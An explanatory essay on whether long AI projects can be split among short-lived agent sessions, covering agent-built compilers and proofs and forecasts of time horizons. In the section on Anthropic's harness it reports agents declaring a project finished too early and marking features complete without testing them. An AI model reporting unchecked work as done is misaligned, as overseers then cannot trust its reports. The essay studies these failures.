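Most of these experiments used tasks in which a worker has to carry very little information from one stretch to the next, or in which someone had already decided where to divide the work. Research often has neither advantage. In the tests closest to actual research, agents try to improve the training of AI models.

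METR's RE-Bench, an early experiment of this kind from November 2024, gave AI agents and human experts seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. With two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents did best when researchers divided the agents' time into many short, separate attempts and kept the best result. No information passed between those attempts, so they show only that these agents made poor use of a long session.

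The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025) comes closer to testing a handoff. It builds on a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Each record holder publishes their code, and the next person can start from it. The benchmark uses 19 of these steps from one record to the next. For each step, an agent gets the earlier record's code and has to match the later record's speed, with or without a hint about what changed. Some hints outline the new program, others describe the improvement in words, and the fullest read like a short research paper.

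The reasoning models of early 2025 struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints. The hints may have left out something important that an idea's inventor knows, or the agents may have been weak at programming and running experiments. The second explanation could matter more, because the agents had the complete earlier program and could measure whether each change made training faster. Running the same tests with current models would help to show how much each explanation contributes.

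The contest is better evidence about handoffs than the agents' failures are. The contest had some continuity, because some people set several records. But newcomers also picked up strangers' programs, found improvements nobody had described to them, and left faster code for the next person.

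## Reports of AI systems finishing long projects in short sessions

Since late 2025, AI developers have described several projects in which many AI instances together did work that would take people months or years. Nobody ran any of these projects with one continuous instance for comparison, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. But most accounts give enough detail to work out roughly how long one instance ran, what it passed on to the next, what checked the results, and whether a person coordinated the project.

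### Engineers who arrive with no memory

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long AI project to a software team that works in shifts, where every engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. ("Harness" is another word for scaffolding.)

*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the Anthropic post, describes several ways agents failed when building a large program. Some tried to write everything at once, ran out of context halfway through, and left broken code with no documentation. Later agents saw how much was already there and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish.

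Anthropic addressed this by having an initial agent turn the request into files for every later session. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, these files include a list of features, flags that record whether each feature passes its tests, a progress file, a start-up script, and a repository that stores every version of the code. The engineers kept the feature list in a strict data format because the models were less likely to overwrite it.

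A new agent doesn't need a feel for how close the project is to completion if a list shows which features still fail. But someone has to be able to write that list at the beginning, and the chemist could not have listed the features of an answer she didn't yet have.

Sometimes a fresh start helped because of how the model behaved, regardless of the project. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early as it neared the limit of its context window. The engineers dealt with this by clearing the context, and they give that fix as an example of a design choice that can become outdated as models improve.

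### A compiler from nearly 2,000 sessions

In February 2026 Anthropic published a much larger test of the same approach. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile Linux, a very large and demanding program.

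The average session lasted less than three hours, even assuming all 16 agents ran day and night. It produced about 70,000 tokens, or some 175 textbook pages. An agent began each session with no context and spent a good deal of time working out the state of the project from the READMEs and progress files that earlier sessions had left. It then claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, did the task, merged the result with the other agents' work, and removed the claim. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

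No agent coordinated the others or managed the long-term goals. Each usually picked whatever seemed the most obvious next problem. So none of the agents was a continuous thinker, but Carlini followed the project throughout and put most of his effort into the tests.

Carlini's biggest contribution came when the agents reached Linux. Until then, each agent could take a different failing test, but compiling Linux was one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and gave the rest to the new compiler. If the result didn't run, the fault had to involve the files in the second group, and an agent could narrow it down from there. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files.

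This is the planning problem from Cotra's scheme of 80-hour agents. Two thousand short sessions could do the work once someone had divided it, but at the hardest point a person had to work out how to divide it. It isn't clear that he needed two weeks' knowledge of the project for that. An experienced engineer might well think on the first day of comparing a new compiler with an old one.

Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Something similar happened to Naur's compiler after its authors left, though it took years. Carlini added tests that blocked such changes, but he still couldn't get the agents to overcome several limitations. Their compiler produced less efficient code than GCC with all optimisations switched off.

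The limit could come from the handoffs between sessions or from the model. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Its successor, Opus 4.6, produced one that could. The better model therefore overcame at least part of the limit, even though its agents still had no memory of earlier sessions.

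People have also been writing C compilers for decades, so the agents could rely on what the model had learned about them in training. Simon Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM and thought the result was more like a competent textbook implementation than an experimental research compiler.

### Months of work, or many short jobs

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research covers two even larger software projects, which he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. His agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of it reusable, and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

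He attributes the success to how easy the work was to check. An agent can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving the program against them. If it makes a bad decision, a test will probably fail and another agent can fix the problem, so few mistakes ruin the project. He thought agents would succeed at such tasks half the time at lengths of a month to several years, but nine times out of ten only at much shorter lengths.

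The commenter who proposed the decomposed time horizon suspected that people who knew little about such projects could have completed them by working one after another. If so, the agents' success is weak evidence about projects that depend on years of understanding. Greenblatt replied that AI systems are unusually good at taking in a written project state. That is a reason to expect AI to manage with even shorter episodes than people on work that can be divided, but it doesn't really address the objection.

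But the objection partly answers whether long projects can be split, because it implies that software projects lasting years may need no more than days from any one worker. How much research resembles those projects is still disputed.

Greenblatt's other results suggest that easy checking doesn't always lead to much progress. He gave the same system a difficult AI research problem, which was to improve something that others had already optimised well. Improvements were again easy and cheap to check, but the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to investigate, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

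Would an agent that remembered the whole project have done better? Greenblatt expects large gains from having a person give the agents 15 minutes of tips every day or so, because they often make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who knows little about the project. Somebody like that can't be supplying accumulated understanding. What the agents lacked seems to have been ordinary good judgement, which a newcomer can bring along. (They weren't very good at acting on advice either.)

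### Agents that lost track

In August 2026 Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, so nobody had to devise the proof strategy. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, limited his mathematical input to occasionally setting priorities, such as getting one major theorem finished soon.

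Several of the first attempts failed, even though the agents had a complete proof to follow. They made some early progress but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

The project succeeded after Peng moved it to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of theorem statements, much like the blueprints that human volunteers use, and agents consult the graph to decide what to prove next. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results to reuse. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 tokens (about 500 pages) for each theorem in the final proof. The finished code was too long for any single agent to view at once.

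A better record helped where the agents' own understanding of the project had failed. But Prove2Me also made Lean run faster, which may account for some of the improvement. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting routine generated code.

A chain of sessions can also stall without the AI system detecting it. In early 2026 a small project had an AI system work in repeated cycles on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An outside critic told the people running the project that the work had been repeating itself for five cycles. *An AI bet on its own future. The clock starts now* (2026), an update on the project, rates its progress towards a proof at zero out of ten. As with Greenblatt's agents, it took someone with little involvement in the work to see that it had gone wrong.

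### A day and a half on the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how common the primes are. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown over several decades that at least 41.6% of them do.

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member, Jarred Sumner, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, further instances that each take on part of a job. The whole effort used 31 million output tokens over two sessions.

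Two of the subagents developed the key mathematical ideas, and 13 more contributed ideas to those two. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Thirteen checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. The subagents also tested their claims against known zeros, looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already made the discovery, and proved the result again from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then validated it, and another staff member worked with Claude to write a version that Lean could check.

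Claude's own account of the run, which Anthropic published alongside the paper, includes a long list of abandoned approaches, with a brief explanation of why each one failed. One entry is a side theorem that the agents had proved and refereed but never used.

Sumner isn't a mathematician, and his messages were mostly variations on "keep going". No human supplied mathematical continuity, and no instance could have worked on the second attempt for longer than a day and a half. But Claude coordinated everyone else's work during that time, so the run may have had a continuous thinker throughout.

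Much of the understanding Claude needed was already in print. In 1973 the mathematician Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros that worked only if the hypothesis was true. Four other mathematicians had recently removed this assumption in a series of papers. Claude found that combining their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri gave a better bound. Combining them took some boldness, according to Anthropic, but others had written up the earlier work well enough for a newcomer to use.

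### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid can do this when a smooth outside force acts on it.

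OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) sets out how the work went:

1. On 1 September, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Different groups got different versions of each question, so some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. It was the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out friction.
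3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. After the groups had explored different approaches for a while, staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such insights found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

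Agents could communicate within their own group and sent 2.7 million messages about the problem. Ideas passed between groups as written summaries, and the group that succeeded had inherited one. Staff also replaced the model partway through with a version that had trained for longer. The new agents could receive what the first ones had learned only as text, though that text may have included the first agents' full working.

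No agent could have worked for more than 88 hours, but that is not a short episode when measured by how much an agent can write in that time. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. Divided evenly among 10,000 agents, that is 13 million each, or about 370 textbook pages an hour for 88 hours. A single agent may therefore have done far more thinking than a person could in the same time. If all 10,000 had run from the beginning, their combined running time would have been about a century. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

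OpenAI's staff contributed by choosing where to search, which they could do after a few days of watching results. They began because they had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. This unusual hint gave them good reason to think such problems were now within reach.

The rumour turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had been using Claude to develop a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that progress was slow for most of a year, until Alpöge and Buckmaster proved in August that the Euler equations can break down in this way. Their version included an outside force, unlike OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair proved the forced version first. It says that its researchers and agents saw none of their work before publication,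 but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's in November.

OpenAI reported no solution to any of the other Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Staff moved agents away from those problems after the Euler result, so nobody knows how the searches would have ended.

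### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, again working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

This project depended the most clearly on one person. Alpöge says that as a student he secretly planned to take on the problem decades later, and tried to learn every tool he could imagine using on it. His published timeline begins on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI had just released, and ends on 16 November. He had noticed that an argument in OpenAI's work resembled Stepanov's method but lacked one of its main ingredients. Stepanov's method proves a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting.

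That ingredient is *multiplicity*. Stepanov's method uses polynomials that equal zero many times at the same points, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge combined two ideas in a toy version of the problem, then steered the work towards a realistic setting where the same tricks might work. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts, which carry functions from one kind of symmetry to another. Each lift in a chain would serve as one extra zero.

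By then Alpöge was working in an area he had never mastered, and he says Claude far outpaced him from that point. His main example is that Claude suggested a chain of about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, which would be a thousand links for the numbers up to a million. He expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge recognised a clue in OpenAI's work, much as the chemist did with the kink. Two earlier attempts, Sumner's in August and OpenAI's in September, involved no one who had studied the problem for years, and neither produced a proof. But OpenAI abandoned its attempt within days, and neither attempt could draw on the October result that Alpöge started from. He may also have had a better model. So the comparison favours having a continuous thinker, but it falls far short of proving that the project needed one.

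Other mathematicians are unsure how to divide the credit. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the most adept person anywhere at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge had not disclosed how much computing he used. Quanta Magazine, as cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), contrasts the months that Alpöge and Claude worked together with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt each.

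Alpöge didn't understand the whole proof when he released it, and according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), nobody else could explain it from end to end either. He published 17 million lines of Lean in about 175,000 files, with almost no comments and no accompanying paper. A prose version that he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. Mathematicians could still be sure that the proof was right. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

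So the one person who followed the whole project supplied much of its direction but did not hold the finished argument in memory; its details were in the files.

### Taking over 17 million lines

Volunteers then picked up the published proof and tried to shorten it by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that they found this would remove only about 8% of the code, and that their trimmed version never compiled. The final argument made up 6.6% of the code. Nearly everything else built the tools it needed, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

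Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, several colleagues and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, which they had produced by rewriting the proof instead of trimming it. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short version passed all the same kinds of check.

A small team with AI help condensed an enormous and almost uncommented record within days, whereas the editors in Alexander's story need years of study first. The team worked at the same company as Alpöge and could perhaps ask him questions, but he couldn't have explained most of it. For material that a computer can check, reload time may now be very short even when the record is very poor, because an editor who misunderstands something finds out immediately.

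Explaining the ideas to people is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to write a guide to the proof. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long but relied on 13 assumptions it did not prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that mathematicians will need years to distil the ideas.

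### What happens when a check takes months

| Project | Running time | AI instances | Output tokens | What checked the result | A person's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 at a time, in nearly 2,000 sessions | 140 million | Test suites and GCC | Wrote the tests and divided up the hardest task |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 11 days | Dozens | 6 billion | Lean | Occasionally set priorities |
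| Zeta zeros | 1.5 days, after a failed first attempt | About 60 | 31 million | Other instances, mathematicians and Lean | Encouragement |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | About 10,000 | 130 billion | Lean | Chose problems, moved agents, passed on insights |
| Riemann hypothesis | About 6 weeks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Lean | An expert steered the work |

A reliable check lets a large group benefit from a good idea that only a few agents have. If an idea would occur to one agent in a thousand, about ten agents in a group of 10,000 will have it, and one valid proof is enough. Voting, as Meyerson and colleagues used it, would discard that idea.

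The same arithmetic would apply to the chemist's kink. If 30% of chemists would follow it up, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten working separately would.

But they would then have to test their ideas on real cells. Claude could try and discard 650 ideas about the zeta function without losing much time. If each idea about the battery needed one cell, and a cell took three months to fail, a rig that held forty cells would need 17 rounds to test 650 ideas, which is more than four years. A bigger laboratory could test more ideas side by side, but adding agents would not make a cell fail sooner. Greenblatt's agents faced a mild form of this delay on the AI research problem, where they spent a lot of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

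Waiting for results doesn't itself require a continuous thinker, but when checks are slow, researchers can no longer try nearly every idea. Someone has to choose which forty to test in a cell, and to make that choice in her third year, the chemist would draw on several hundred cells she had already watched fail.

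## Estimates of how long one AI instance must be able to work

Several forecasters have estimated how long a task an AI system must be able to complete before it could take over large projects. Their estimates range from two working weeks to a hundred years of one person's labour, partly because they disagree about whether such projects can be split.

### From two weeks to a century

The lowest estimate is 80 hours, from Ajeya Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post, apart from a blog reader's tentative guess of eight hours. This figure depends on the assumption that projects divide almost perfectly among agents with good records, which Cotra doubts.

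The next estimate, one month, has a different basis. Steve Newman writes on Second Thoughts that some people think an AI that can do month-long tasks may be ready for projects of any size, because planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes take the same skills at every scale. This argument doesn't require that a project divide neatly among strangers. If it is right, a project's length beyond a month would limit an AI no more than it limits people.

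*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written to accompany AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives each author's estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to be a *superhuman coder*. Such a system could do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. Lifland's was 10 years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years.

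Lifland's figure is so high partly because METR tests models on tasks that are easier in some ways than real ones. For real coding work, timed with the best engineers, the threshold in the forecast is six months (with an interval from one week to 12 years). For METR's kind of task, the threshold is 20 times longer to make up for the difference.

Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated some of those differences separately, in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. Both thought that learning to handle very large codebases would take three months. Lifland thought that learning to work without ready-made tests or detailed instructions would take six months, and Jurkovic thought it would take three. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected 11 months for large codebases and 18 for working without tests or instructions. So Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters expected the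 lack of tests and instructions to be a bigger obstacle than the size of the project.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo now make such forecasts at the AI Futures Project. They focus on the *Automated Coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon this requires from three years to one.

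Newman sets the highest threshold, arguing that AI will not fully automate software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years or more, like the one at Scalyr.

| Whose figure | Threshold | Working hours | What AI could then do | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 80 hours | 80 | Make progress on software projects of any size | A chain of agents with good records |
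| The view Newman disputes | 1 month | 167 | Carry out software projects of any size | An AI applying the same skills repeatedly |
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 250 | All the coding at an AI company | Many fast agents |
| Kokotajlo | 1 year | 2,000 | Replace an AI company's software engineers | Not specified |
| Lifland | 10 years | 20,000 | All the coding at an AI company | Many fast agents |
| Newman | 100 person-years | 200,000 | Fully automate software engineering | AIs that keep learning about the project |

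All of these thresholds are for software. Lifland and Jurkovic exclude coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue, although they guess that a superhuman coder would be at least as good at this as the median researcher at a leading AI company.

There are fewer figures for research. Richard Ngo thought that an AI able to beat experts who had a year to work on a task would beat people at basically everything. The language-model researcher who replied to Newman expected that by 2028 AI could do projects that a company might give two or three people for three to six months, or between 1,000 and 3,000 hours of work. Both figures are guesses, and METR's latest tests are a reason not to apply the software thresholds to research. The models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

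### The horizon of a system and the life of an instance

Most of these figures are not estimates of how long one instance must be able to work. METR tests a model together with its scaffolding and counts the whole system as one agent, even if the scaffolding clears the context or starts new instances. A system could therefore have a ten-year time horizon even if no single instance did more than a week's work.

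So Cotra's and Newman's estimates could both be right. Her 80 hours is the length of one worker's task in a chain, while his 200,000 hours is the size of the whole project. They disagree about whether a chain of short-lived workers could complete such a project. If large projects need engineers who have spent years learning one system, as Newman believes, each instance would have to last for years or learn in some other way.

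METR tries to exclude tasks that divide too easily. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems would be a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

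Several people couldn't easily do that debugging at the same time, but a newcomer with a good list of the fixes already tried might be able to continue it. So even a very long time horizon on METR's tasks would not show that any single instance had to remember everything.

### How long the horizons are now

In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

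When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the model runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update added much longer tasks. Faisal's horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, as does the doubling time of 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours.

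*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. If those times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then really be 17 hours or 92, and 92 hours is above Cotra's threshold. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

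Results from inside AI companies are less impressive. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data like these with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The chart implied that the best model on 1 September would succeed 80% of the time on 26.7-hour tasks. By Naam's ratios, the actual task length at that success rate was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The gap is partly due to the companies not using the best model available. For the same models, the horizon is 33 times shorter inside OpenAI and 41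 times shorter inside Google than the chart implies.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the requests inside a company were impossible as stated, no AI could reach 80% success, however short the tasks were. Naam considers this objection but still thinks the forecasts are far too optimistic. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the newest rate, if both kinds of horizon grow equally fast. But Naam finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

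### What the disagreement amounts to in years

A horizon of 200,000 hours is 2,500 times as long as one of 80 hours, so going from one to the other takes about 11.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, that would take 79 months. It would take 45 months at four months per doubling, and 41 at the newest rate of 3.6. The disagreement about the threshold therefore changes the estimated date by more than three years, even at the fastest of these rates.

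METR's earlier suite gives a similar result. Metavert reports a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, the same 11.3 doublings would take 48 months, or 39 to 59 months across the interval. The choice of threshold affects the date more than the error in current measurements does, since a 2.3-fold error in today's horizon would change the date by only about four months.

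Newman did this calculation when the longest horizons were about two hours. He counted roughly 16 doublings to 100 person-years. At seven months per doubling, that gave a date around the start of 2035. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, the remaining 12.3 doublings would take until mid-2030 at the newest rate. Newman would add a few more years for AI to go from succeeding half the time to full competence.

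The success rate that a threshold requires also affects when models reach it. The figures from Jurkovic, Lifland and Kokotajlo are for 80% success. In METR's early data, a model's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, or about eight months.

Company plans also imply thresholds. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 870 hours by then, or five months of work. Newman thought the goal was clearly inconsistent with the trend when OpenAI announced it, and by his threshold it still is. The goal looks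 much more realistic if a one-month horizon is enough.

### Do longer horizons get easier to reach?

These dates assume a constant doubling time. Many forecasters expect each doubling to become easier once an AI can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. Lifland and Jurkovic point out that for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Newman quotes an unpublished forecast with the same argument, that a system with these skills would get through longer tasks by applying them over and over.

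In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa also sees a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. He says artificial general intelligence would arguably have an infinite one. A horizon that doubled at a constant rate would never become infinite.

Time horizons may also grow faster because large projects can be split. If Cotra's colleague Tom is right that the time one person would need overstates how hard these projects are, horizons measured by that time should rise sharply once AI systems can do the pieces and combine them. Cotra wrote in March 2026 that this should be starting "about now".

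Lifland and Jurkovic represented faster growth by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, the total time for n doublings is

d + 0.9d + 0.9²d + … = 10d·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings takes less than ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the horizon would therefore pass every finite threshold within three years. Jurkovic gave this kind of growth a 40% chance and constant doubling times a 50% chance, while Lifland gave each 45%. Both gave a 10% chance to each doubling taking 10% longer than the one before.

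The table applies the three patterns to a horizon that starts at 40 hours and takes 3.6 months to double the first time. The last three columns show how many months the horizon takes to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 16 | 20 | 26 |
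| 20,000 hours | 9.0 | 22 | 32 | 49 |
| 200,000 hours | 12.3 | 26 | 44 | 80 |

The pattern matters a great deal if Newman's threshold is right and hardly at all if Cotra's is. This sensitivity is also a weakness of the AI Futures Project's forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move their date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

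The doubling time for task length has fallen from seven months to 3.6, as we would expect if doublings get easier. But AI companies have also trained their models much more heavily to work as agents, which could have shortened the doubling time even if longer tasks were no easier to reach.

William Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data gives the argument little support. Fithian found that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds about the same amount of difficulty for AI, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty stays flat. The argument predicts that the increases will shrink as tasks get longer. They may still shrink for tasks of several weeks, where there are few measurements.

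Newman objects that a larger project needs new skills. He thinks the skills that were enough to build the first version of Writely would have been inadequate at Scalyr, and often a hindrance. Putting off problems is sensible in a four-month project that may come to nothing, but it can be ruinous in a system that has to run for ten years.

Newman names three abilities that large projects require and that he found lacking in AI: picking out the details that matter in everything a project produces, gradually becoming expert in one particular system, and examining how the team works and where it gets stuck. Only becoming expert clearly requires either the same worker to stay or a new instance to inherit what an earlier one learned. A capable newcomer could do a good deal of the rest from the records, and it took an outsider to notice that the AI system working in cycles on the Riemann hypothesis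 had been repeating itself. Meeting much of his objection therefore requires better models rather than instances that run longer.

### Forecasting without a threshold

The AI Futures Project no longer relies on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Their favourite alternative is *coding uplift*, which measures how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

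In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Predictions based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue gave similar dates.

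These methods leave open whether projects can be split. If engineers work 20 times faster, the reason could be that one agent can complete a whole project, or that people have become good at dividing projects among many agents.

In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely entirely on such AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

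If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be only about 490 hours at the end of 2027, or roughly three months of work. So if Lifland and colleagues are right, either a three-month horizon is enough for AI research or horizons will soon grow much faster. They do expect AI to speed up its own development. Their forecast is weak evidence about fields such as the chemist's, where experiments take longer and are harder to interpret.

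### Instances that last longer

Developers could enable longer projects by giving each instance a larger context window. The C compiler that Anthropic's agents built took 140 million output tokens. An instance with a million-token window would have filled it 140 times with output alone.

A window large enough for the whole project would take a lot of computation, because part of the computation quadruples when the text doubles in length. One stretch of 140 million tokens would need about 140 times as much of this part as 140 separate stretches of a million tokens.

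An instance could instead learn by updating its parameters as it works. This is closer to what Newman describes when veterans of a long project automatically write code that suits its design. It might also preserve the chemist's feel for a failing cell.

A company could run many long-lived instances by copying one, because an instance's context and parameters are data. If one instance spent 300 hours learning to recognise failing cells, a thousand copies could start the next day with the same experience, which is impossible with people. Combining what the copies later learned separately would be harder than making the copies.

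A three-year project would outlast many generations of models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and OpenAI replaced its model partway through a project that lasted 88 hours. A new model can read an old one's notes, but it can't simply take over the changes that learning made to the old one's parameters. Even a system that learned on the job would therefore need good written records, unless its developers were willing to keep using an outdated model.

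### Records that make short lives enough

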